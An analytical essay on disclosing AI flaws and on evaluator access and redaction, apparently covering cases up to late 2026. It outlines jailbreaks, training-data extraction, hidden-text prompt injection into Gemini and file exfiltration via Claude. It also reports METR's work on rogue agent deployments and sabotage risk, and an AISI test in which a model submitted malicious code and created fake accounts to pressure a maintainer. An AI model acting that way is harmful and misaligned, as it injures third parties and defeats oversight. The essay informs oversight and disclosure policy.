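In April 2025 CERT/CC published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a public warning about two bypasses that worked on several AI services. Developers train their models in similar ways, so a method that defeats one model often defeats others. A finder has to decide whether one company's delay should hold up publication for all of them. If eight developers each have an independent 80% chance of finishing a repair within 90 days, the chance that all eight will finish in time is only about 17%. Publishing on a fixed date will therefore usually expose some developer's users, but waiting for the slowest developer could delay the warning indefinitely.

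Other companies also build products on these models. The hospital's booking vendor might add a chatbot that depends on a particular version of an AI developer's model. When the developer releases a safer version, the vendor still has to check that the chatbot works with it. CERT/CC warns that companies often include other people's models in their products without being able to examine them, much as they do with ready-made software components. *Mind the Gap* lists the ownership of a vulnerability among the unresolved problems. In this case, the AI developer can blame the vendor's instructions to the chatbot, and the vendor can blame the model.

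### Where a deadline fits better, and where it fails

The developer of a hosted model can change it for everyone at once, which isn't possible with the hospital's booking software. Hospitals don't have to install anything, so the finder doesn't need the extra month that Project Zero used to allow after a repair. Attackers also can't download the repair and compare it with the old version to work out the flaw. For an ordinary bug in a hosted AI service, a deadline could therefore be shorter than for installed software. The *Responsible disclosure policy* of HiddenLayer, a company that specialises in AI security, already sets a fairly short limit of 60 days, with a possible 30 more in special circumstances.

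The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded. Hospitals that run old software have a reason to update it, because they and their patients are the likely victims of an attack, whereas someone who downloaded a model for help with a weapon is the attacker and has a reason to keep the old version.

Fixing a flaw doesn't necessarily make its details safe to publish. A bypass that one company has blocked may still work on a competitor's model, or on the same company's next one. If a chatbot reveals someone's home address, the address is still private information after the developer stops the leak.

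### The extraction of ChatGPT's training data

A case from 2023 shows how a 90-day deadline worked for a flaw of this kind. Language models memorise some of their training text, which can include personal information. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of this memorised text an outsider could recover. Most of the team worked at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind.

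The researchers began with models whose training text was public, so they could check every match. They had each of nine models produce a billion tokens (words or parts of words) and searched the training text for identical passages at least 50 tokens long. Between about 0.2% and 1.4% of the output was memorised. Larger models generally produced more memorised text than smaller ones in the same family.

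ChatGPT, which then ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, at first seemed to reveal almost none of the text it had memorised, because OpenAI had trained it to behave like a helpful assistant. The team then found a type of prompt that made it produce ordinary internet text instead of an assistant's replies. This prompt produced training text 150 times as often as earlier methods. OpenAI had not published the training data, so the team checked the output against nine terabytes of text from public collections. They recovered more than ten thousand memorised examples for about $200 in fees and estimated that spending more would yield over ten times as many.

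The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July and reported it to OpenAI on 30 August. They gave OpenAI 90 days, until 28 November, and then published. Part of the finding had already become public in the 50 days before the report. In early August, several other researchers independently came across the same odd behaviour and discussed it openly, although they didn't realise that the text came from the training data.

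In December the technology news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had started answering the published prompt with a warning about OpenAI's terms of use. OpenAI could make that change for all its users at once, but it did not remove the memorised text from the model. Members of the team later recovered training data from OpenAI's models by a different method.

The deadline was still useful because Nasr and colleagues wanted to warn other companies not to use language models where privacy matters without extreme safeguards, and those companies could act on the warning whether or not OpenAI had a full fix. The case was also easier than many because the attack worked on only one of the hosted models the team tested. One company could respond to it, and publication did not obviously endanger other companies' customers. For the open models in the study, no deadline could have removed the memorised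 text from copies people already had.

### Reports that developers decline

The finder and the developer often do not discuss a disclosure date, because the developer does not accept that the behaviour is a vulnerability. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products. They found 36% had no public way to report a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

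Companies that did mention AI flaws mostly welcomed reports of those that resembled ordinary security flaws. Unauthorised access to data was in scope in all nine mentions, and model theft in nine of ten. Safeguard bypasses were in scope in only three of eleven mentions, and false statements by a model in one of seven.

The companies gave several reasons for these exclusions. Meta said that nobody can reproduce some problems consistently, and OpenAI said that it can't fix some problems directly. Google said that preventing bypasses completely may not be feasible, and that a bypass affects only the user's own session. This last reason makes sense if the user is the person at risk, for instance someone who tricks a chatbot into insulting them, but it makes little sense if the user is asking for help to hurt other people.

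Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with 320 publicly reported AI incidents. Most of the incidents involved harmful content, but the policies concentrated on technical attacks. A finder may therefore have the most trouble reporting the problems that the public encounters most often.

In September 2025 Viktor Markopoulos, of the security company FireTail, told Google that an attacker could influence Gemini, Google's AI assistant, by putting text that the reader would not see in an email or calendar invitation. Google replied that this was social engineering (tricking people), not a security bug, and took no action. FireTail published its findings and explained how companies could look for such attacks in their own records. FireTail said that ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot resisted the same trick, which suggests that a remedy existed.

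The next month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way to make Claude send a user's files to an attacker. Anthropic's bounty programme closed the report within about an hour as out of scope. Rehberger published the finding a few days later, and Anthropic then acknowledged that such leaks were in scope and that it should not have closed the report.

Both finders published soon after the refusal, with no embargo to protect users. A company that says a flaw is not a vulnerability has little reason to demand secrecy about it. Bounty terms could therefore release finders from any promise of silence when the company declines a report. That would work well for a flaw like the one in Gemini, but it would be dangerous for a bypass that produces instructions for a weapon, because nobody would then have a duty to repair the flaw or keep the method secret. Finders of such a bypass need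 somewhere else to report it.

### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) that neither of the usual ways to report an AI flaw ensures that anyone fixes it. Some people email the developer and hear nothing more, and others shame the company on social media. Longpre led a group of 34 specialists who proposed an alternative in March 2025. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise its three main parts:

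- Finders would fill in a standard report with the system, the dates, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. For a flaw in a model's answers, they would add how often it appears.
- Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. They would let finders report anonymously, and promise not to take legal action unless they had evidence that a researcher had broken the programme's rules.
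- A Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone who could help, including other developers, companies that host models and government agencies.

The proposal has no single deadline. For sensitive flaws, the centre would choose a suitable delay before publication and handle requests for more time, but the public would eventually see the report. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, describe the general approach as "default to disclosure". The proposal is closest to publication through a public authority, with a presumption that the authority will publish. Much would depend on how firmly the centre refused extensions. Finders would also need to keep the right to publish on their own, or the developers' veto would pass to the centre.

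Cattell and colleagues focus on who decides whether a flaw is real. They want every developer to publish a model card, which states the model's purpose and known limits. Any unexpected behaviour outside that stated purpose and scope would count as a flaw. If the developer rejected a report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the developer's confidential data without showing it to the finder. Such a panel could have looked at FireTail's report, for example, and at the statistical disputes that a fixed disclosure date does not resolve.

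The weak point is that developers would write their own model cards, so a developer that promised little would have few flaws to answer for. Cattell and colleagues note that one company's card was already too sparse for the purpose. They partly solve this with a "common use" rule, under which flaws in a use become reportable once enough people use the model that way, even if the developer never mentioned it.

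The NCSC and the AI Security Institute considered safeguard bypasses in *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post of 2 September 2025. Professional Security, a trade magazine, reports that they suggested good practice for both bounties and unpaid disclosure programmes. The advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, includes defining clearly what counts as success, dealing with known weaknesses before inviting reports, and making reports easy to track and reproduce. The agencies warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme does not in itself make a model safer. They left open the questions that supporters of deadlines and supporters of agreement most need answered: how to judge severity, how to handle attacks that work on several models, and how public the programmes should be.

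### What had changed by late 2026

Some of these ideas now exist in practice. Longpre and colleagues' 2026 paper on FLARE-AI compared twelve systems for reporting AI problems, of which only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven fields to 53, so a finder who wanted to warn several organisations had to write much the same report several times. The paper found little evidence that developers made reports public or shared them with competitors.

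FLARE-AI replaces these forms with one that has only six required questions. The finder chooses which developers, agencies and databases receive the report, and the system does not keep a copy unless asked. Its creators consulted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, and several organisations promised to connect their systems to it.

In July 2026 Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* announced a link between FLARE-AI and the platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. CERT/CC staff and the university's AI security response team review the reports sent through this link. They can contact all the affected companies, publish a warning and assign a CVE number, the standard public label for a vulnerability. The university set up the response team in 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons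 from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. CERT/CC, which has decades of experience, therefore now does part of the work that Longpre's group wanted a new centre to do.

Legal protection has advanced too. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. On 20 January 2026, HackerOne announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which gives companies standard wording to authorise such research and protect the people who do it. It is separate from HackerOne's existing safe harbour statement for traditional security research.

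AI researchers needed their own wording because their work may not look like hacking. The US Justice Department had announced four years earlier that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. A researcher who studies whether a chatbot gives biased medical advice may not be doing security research, but could still break terms of service that forbid automated data collection. HackerOne has asked the department to extend its promise to AI research.

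Companies choose whether to adopt the new safe harbour, and it mainly protects testing. A company could promise not to sue over the tests and still keep a confidentiality clause in its bounty terms. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) says that outsiders often have no way to report a bypass, that most existing channels require overly broad non-disclosure agreements, and that developers grade reports by criteria they don't explain. It proposes that developers publish their criteria and that an independent clearinghouse be set up. By late 2026, finders had a common form and an experienced coordinator, but AI developers had not agreed on a deadline or on a finder's right to publish. Nobody had yet measured whether FLARE-AI led to more reports or faster repairs.

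### Findings too dangerous to publish

A finder should never publish certain material, however long the developer has had to respond. If a bypass produces usable instructions for a biological weapon, those instructions stay dangerous after the developer blocks the prompt, because fixing the model doesn't protect people from the weapon. Threatening to publish them after the usual 90 days also puts no pressure on the developer, which knows that a responsible finder won't do it.

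If an image generator produces sexual images of children, keeping or sending the proof may be a crime, even for someone who only wants to report the problem. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warned finders about this. FLARE-AI asks finders at the start whether such material is involved and, if so, directs them to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

Supporters of disclosure reply that a finder can publish the existence and severity of a flaw without explaining how to exploit it. A finder might report that a method the developer had known about since March got a model to answer 14 of 20 forbidden biology questions and still worked in June. Customers and regulators would learn what they needed to know, and the developer would have a reason to act. The finder could also credibly promise to publish such a notice on a fixed date, because it would do little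 harm. AI Frontiers recommends telling developers' customers, policymakers and the wider public that a bypass exists as soon as this is safe.

A bare notice that a safeguard bypass exists would give attackers little new information, because AISI has already reported that it could find one for every system it tested. The objection that even a bare notice shows attackers that a search will succeed is therefore weak for this kind of flaw. A notice that named the subject or style of the prompt would reveal more.

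A more serious problem is that readers can't check the claim. The finder may exaggerate, and the developer may deny everything. A coordinator could settle the dispute by repeating the test in private and publishing only the success rate. A published hash of the full report, like those in Anthropic's ledger, is no substitute for this test because it wouldn't show that the evidence was sound.

*Securing AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, takes the opposite view, arguing that disclosures about machine learning should include working exploits more often. Users frequently adapt these systems to their own needs, and may be unable to tell whether a flaw affects them without trying the attack. This is a good reason to share a method with affected companies, but it doesn't require the finder to give it to everyone. Companies can also often test a bypass with a forbidden but harmless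 request.

### Three findings under the three rules

Suppose the hospital's booking vendor adds a chatbot that runs on a hosted model, and it tells one patient about another's appointment because the vendor's servers have mixed up two conversations. If a hired tester finds this bug, the client can repair it quickly and tell nobody, although data protection law may require a report if patients have already seen each other's details. If an outsider finds it, a deadline works at least as well as it does for the login bypass, because one company can repair the bug for every hospital at once and the details are then no use to attackers. Publication by agreement would probably produce a similar date, and the vendor has no good reason to ask for a long delay. Patients whose appointments the chatbot revealed still need to know, and only publication or a legal duty to tell them reliably ensures that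 they find out.

Suppose someone finds a prompt that gets past the safeguards of five companies' models. If one company commissioned the test and owns the report, it can strengthen its own model and leave its competitors exposed, and may even gain from their embarrassment. If the finder published the prompt after 90 days, attackers could use it on any model that still accepted it. Publishing only by agreement avoids this, but if all five companies have to consent, the slowest can block publication. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could tell all five at once and set a single date for a notice that gives the prompt's success rate on each model but not the prompt itself. The companies would then have a deadline for reducing that rate, even if they could never bring it to zero. The prompt could stay secret for longer, because it might also work on the next generation of models.

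The hardest of these findings to handle is a dangerous capability in an open-weight model. Before release, an evaluator hired by the developer might find that the model gives expert help with a biological weapon. The report is most useful then, because the developer can still withhold the weights. A rule that lets the developer keep the report secret leaves that decision to the company that wants to release the model.

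If an outsider discovers the capability a month after release, the developer can do very little before a disclosure deadline. It can take down the official download and remove the dangerous knowledge from its next model, but copies of this one will remain in circulation. Publishing only the existence and severity of the finding also offers much less protection than it does for a bypass, because attackers who know which model has the capability can download it and ask for the dangerous knowledge.

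This is the best case for going to a public authority first. The authority could warn the companies that make DNA to order, ask hosting sites to remove the model, and help hospitals prepare before the model's name became public. The authority would need a time limit, however, because other people can download the same model and run the same tests, so the finding might stay secret for only a few weeks. A government could also be tempted to use the extra time to avoid embarrassment or to study the capability for its own purposes.

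## Whether outside evaluators can get access without giving up the right to publish

The researchers who extracted training data from ChatGPT in 2023 needed an ordinary account and about $200. But an outsider needs the developer's permission to test a model before its release, to read its raw chain of thought (the text it writes while working through a problem), or to see the developer's records of what its AI agents have done wrong. The developer can refuse, or agree on condition that it decides what becomes public. An evaluator who accepts that condition is in much the same position as the tester the hospital hired.

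Evaluators who test only released models miss a lot. Some models never go on sale, and Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a model may already be helping a company's staff build its successor while outsiders are still studying the previous model.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI systems, has negotiated access with several developers and published many of the terms. It ran its early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. METR later asked people not to describe that work as an audit.

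### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the AI agents they used internally. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including raw chains of thought, and shared unpublished information about how it used and monitored its agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop.

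METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then decided which of its unpublished facts METR could use, and METR wrote a single public report covering all four. The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and told them it was a notice, not a request for permission. It then made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

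This was a real gain, because some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its evaluations for approval. A company with that power can block a report's conclusion. If the company can only withhold facts, the conclusion is harder to support, but the evaluator can still publish it.

Suppose an evaluator has ten pieces of evidence about an agent, five reassuring and five alarming, and concludes that the agent is dangerous. The company withholds four of the alarming ones. Readers then see five reassuring facts, one alarming fact and a conclusion that doesn't seem to follow. They can make sense of the mismatch only if the evaluator is allowed to tell them that important evidence is missing. If the company also controlled the conclusion, readers might see a report that looked consistent but was wrong.

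METR used that right sparingly, mentioning a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgement. According to its summary, no company redacted anything important to those conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. Companies did remove some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the report doesn't mark where, so readers have to trust METR's view that those details were not essential.

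Until a company approved the use of its unpublished information, it could also leave the pilot for any reason without any announcement. If a fifth company had joined in February, read an alarming private report and left, the public report could look exactly as it does now. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers can't rule it out. A company's absence from the report could mean a bad result or no test, as it could when a software vendor shows no test report. METR could have removed this uncertainty by naming the participants at the start, though some might then have refused to take part.

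It is hard to say how much the exit option increased METR's access. METR was asking four competitors to hand over internal models under an untried process. The access did make its conclusions stronger. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a summary for its supporters, the project could put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. An evaluator can say much more about what a company's agents cannot do after examining the strongest ones.

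Even with the agreements, the public report appeared about two months after the assessment period ended on 16 March. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, so part of the warning was already going out of date when the report was published.

### What METR left out to keep good relations

METR is unusually open about needing strong working relationships with the companies, which it says influenced both the exit option and smaller decisions along the way. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to a redaction. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

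Careful authors often drop weak claims, but if METR was stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones of the same strength, the report would make the companies look slightly better than the evidence did. The missing comparisons probably matter more, because a customer choosing between four developers, or a regulator deciding which one to visit first, would want to know whose controls were weakest. The Bank of England also leaves banks' names out of what it publishes about their security tests, but its supervisors know the names and can insist on repairs, while METR can only try to persuade companies to make them.

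One reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This is a fair description of the bargaining, although the need isn't for money. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. METR's *Updates* records that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It does use large amounts of free computing on the companies' models. A developer that disliked a report therefore couldn't threaten METR's payroll, but it could refuse to take part next time.

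Apart from any fear of embarrassment, developers have reason to be cautious because each evaluator that holds their secrets is another place from which someone could steal them. In August METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a company deciding whether to share its training records would still want to know about both incidents.

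### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR also reviews the risk reports Anthropic writes about its own models. These reviews partly test whether an evaluator that depends on access will criticise the company that grants it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic showed METR drafts with and without redactions, so METR could comment on the redactions as well as the argument. METR was pleased with the process, but warned that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

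In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy. METR reviewed both versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and explained how the two reviews differed. It thought Anthropic had mostly represented the evidence clearly.

The next review was much harsher. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

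The February report also shows that a company can withhold evidence without redacting anything. The report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey, but only summarised them. METR had seen some of this material through other work with Anthropic. But Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any particular redaction, and METR did not consider whether leaving the material out was appropriate. A rule that covered only redactions would not apply to evidence a company left out by writing a less detailed report.

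After the May review, Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data from August, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access". Six people got company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. At least one developer has therefore accepted a damaging public review and then opened up further. That is encouraging, but Anthropic has promised the public more outside scrutiny, and a company more sensitive to criticism might never have let METR in.

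Under the October terms, METR decides whether to publish its risk analysis and what to conclude, while Anthropic controls how much of its unpublished information readers see. Two press reports that seem to conflict can therefore both be true. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over publication of the analysis, and *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) says that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

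Anthropic announced the arrangement before the results came out, which also made it hard to withdraw unnoticed. If METR had then published nothing, people would have asked why.

### What Anthropic removed in November

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model does more of the work of building the next one, a company's systems could improve faster than outsiders can assess them.

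According to Brinsa, most of the METR team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They also thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase, roughly 80% by their subjective estimate. On those figures, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI.

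Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to say whether any of its findings depended significantly on the missing material. These terms follow an approach to transparency that METR had set out on 14 October. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR listed in a table which important evidence it could discuss and which it couldn't.

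The table below compares these terms with METR's earlier ones.

| | Early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude | Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Anthropic assessment, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a company stop METR publishing its conclusions? | Yes | No, but it could leave the pilot beforehand | No |
| Could it withhold unpublished evidence? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could METR say that evidence was missing? | It had no right to | Yes, and it did so if it thought the evidence highly relevant | Yes, including whether its findings depended on it |

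Readers still learned a good deal in November from the published part, which included an analysis of benchmark scores, some from models Anthropic had not released. According to Brinsa, the scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. But when METR changed its assumption about the distribution of question difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Outsiders can examine that analysis and see how uncertain it is.

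The 80% estimate is much harder to check. Things other than AI could have made Anthropic faster, and one researcher there said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. Readers can't see some of the evidence METR used to choose between the explanations, and METR acknowledged that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

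In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks that might stop research from getting faster still. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, but the redacted evidence may also seem more conclusive than it is. METR wrote that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to put it together.

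METR's access also let the public compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said AI had significantly sped up the company's research but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate at a factor just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

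The public statement sounded more certain than the private one, though it wasn't false. Outsiders would probably never have known about the difference if an evaluator hadn't seen both versions and been free to write about it. Anthropic also deserves some credit for not redacting the comparison, which it could have done.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, was also mixed. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR says the review describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

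### Whether the reason for the redactions holds up

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, defended them on similar grounds but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

A penetration-test report becomes much safer to release once the client has repaired the flaws. There is no equivalent fix for details of a training method, but they go out of date as competitors make the same discoveries or move on to other methods. Anthropic could therefore agree to review each redaction after a set period, such as a year, and restore whatever no longer gave anyone an advantage. METR's published terms for the November assessment don't include a date for such a review.

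Anthropic's reason for the redactions also involves both a public and a private interest. If rapid AI progress is dangerous, everyone has some interest in not helping other developers go faster. But a redacted passage may also be worth a great deal of money to Anthropic, and an outsider can't tell which interest led to a particular cut. METR reported Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it. METR could help by stating whether each redaction protects the public, the company or both, but Anthropic would have to let METR describe the cuts more fully than it did in November.

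On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask for a full copy of the assessment. Pip White, who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026) wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

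Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for the unredacted assessment, in confidence, by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said this did not rule out showing it privately to a committee with a duty to scrutinise AI. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

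Byrne has the stronger argument. Competitors can't use a document that stays in a locked room, so the risk of helping them justifies restricting who reads the evidence but not withholding it from everyone. UK banks already show their supervisors test results that would be dangerous to publish. Anthropic can answer that a committee of MPs is not a specialist regulator, that its members change, and that each new reader makes a leak more likely. Anthropic could address those concerns by letting one or two technical advisers read the report on its premises.

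Anthropic's statement that it broadly agrees with METR adds only a little support. Only Anthropic has seen all the evidence, but a finding that its research is speeding up could please investors as well as worry MPs, so agreeing with it isn't simply an admission against the company's interests.

A legislature can also try to compel disclosure. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants Congress to see the full report and whatever else the company knows. If developers expected evaluations to lead to subpoenas, they might share less with evaluators or ask them to put less in writing. American companies reacted similarly when courts began ordering the release of investigators' reports after security breaches.

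### Publishing the evidence as well as the conclusion

Anthropic says it can't share all its safety information with the public because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Under its arrangement with METR, it instead gives evaluators deep access and has them publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions". If Anthropic redacts most of the important evidence, the public mainly gets the conclusions.

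Six weeks before the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators' conclusions are not enough without the evidence behind them. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wrote that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against established rules, but an AI evaluator has to decide which questions to ask and what would count as an answer, and other scientists may reasonably disagree with those choices. Cotra accepts that outsiders have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they shouldn't also have to trust evaluators' scientific judgement, and don't have to if they can read the evidence and form their own view.

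Cotra expects published evidence to help AI companies too. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to exchange detailed safety information in private, so they learn about one another's work mainly from what they publish. Publication also brings in scientists who don't stand to gain from faster development. It lets people judge the evaluators too, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

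That last point matters more as the number of evaluators grows, because if they compete for access, a developer can favour the one that asks for the fewest rights. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. But outsiders can't repeat a test if the report leaves out what the evaluator measured.

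Cotra's first benefit conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting. Everyone welcomes details that let a competitor copy a safety method, but details about how a company trains its models may let a competitor catch up. In a report on how well a company controls its agents, the evaluator can often publish the safety details and leave out the training details. In a report on how fast the company's research is going, the evidence is largely about training and research methods. So the November redactions may have had more to do with the question METR was asking than with Anthropic's attitude to openness.

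An investigation of a particular incident is easier to publish than a general assessment, because the evidence concerns something that has already happened. In July 2026 METR outlined what outsiders should investigate after an AI agent acts against people's intentions, what access they might need and how they should share their findings. In August it published an investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR described its methods in an appendix but did not release its prompts or code. Cotra nevertheless thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. METR could not claim nearly as much for its November assessment.

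Evaluators also have more bargaining power when an AI agent has harmed another organisation, because the developer doesn't hold all the evidence and can't easily deny that there is something to investigate. The victim can publish its own account or give an evaluator its records without asking the developer.

### A test by the UK AI Security Institute

A government evaluator might be freer to publish because it doesn't depend on donations or a developer's goodwill to survive. The UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026 with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

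The institute and Anthropic each published an account in October, about three months after the test. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute's account included results that were awkward for Anthropic. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

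Both sides published in the same month, which suggests that they coordinated, but the timing doesn't show which of them chose the date or whether either could have removed passages from the other's account. An outsider would need to know this to compare the institute's independence with METR's. METR prints its redaction terms at the top of its November reports, and a government evaluator could easily do the same.

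The case also shows that an evaluator can have its own reasons for silence. The institute had run the test that put malicious code into a stranger's project, so the incident was embarrassing for both the institute and the developer. If only those two had known about it, both would have had a motive to keep it quiet. They published anyway, but the project's maintainer was the person most directly affected and needed to know regardless of how long their analysis took.

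Evaluators who work for a government also need permission. Britain has no law that obliges developers to give the institute their unreleased models, and the institute's relationship with developers is partly a partnership. In the letter refusing MPs the unredacted report, White also mentioned Anthropic's work with the institute. A government that values such a partnership may hesitate to publish something that would damage it.

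### What companies have to disclose by law

Most of the access described so far is voluntary. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge while reserving the right to approve everything the evaluator writes.

Three US states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report such an incident. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers,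 starting in 2028.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Time limit for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | – |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

California's law also lets a developer redact the documents it has to publish if this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an authority that later suspects it of hiding something can ask for the original. Readers would be better off with both the developer's explanation and, as in METR's arrangement, an evaluator's account of how much the missing evidence matters.

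A law can require incidents to be reported to the state without requiring anyone to tell the public. California's incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which publishes anonymised summaries once a year. The EU's rule for exploited software flaws is similar, but it also requires the vendor to warn affected users.

The Illinois audits should remove one of the developers' strongest bargaining tools, the ability to refuse evaluation. METR let companies withdraw quietly because they could refuse to take part. A company that must have an audit every year can't do that, and a missing audit would be evidence that something was wrong. An auditor with a legal role also has less need to soften its findings to be allowed back.

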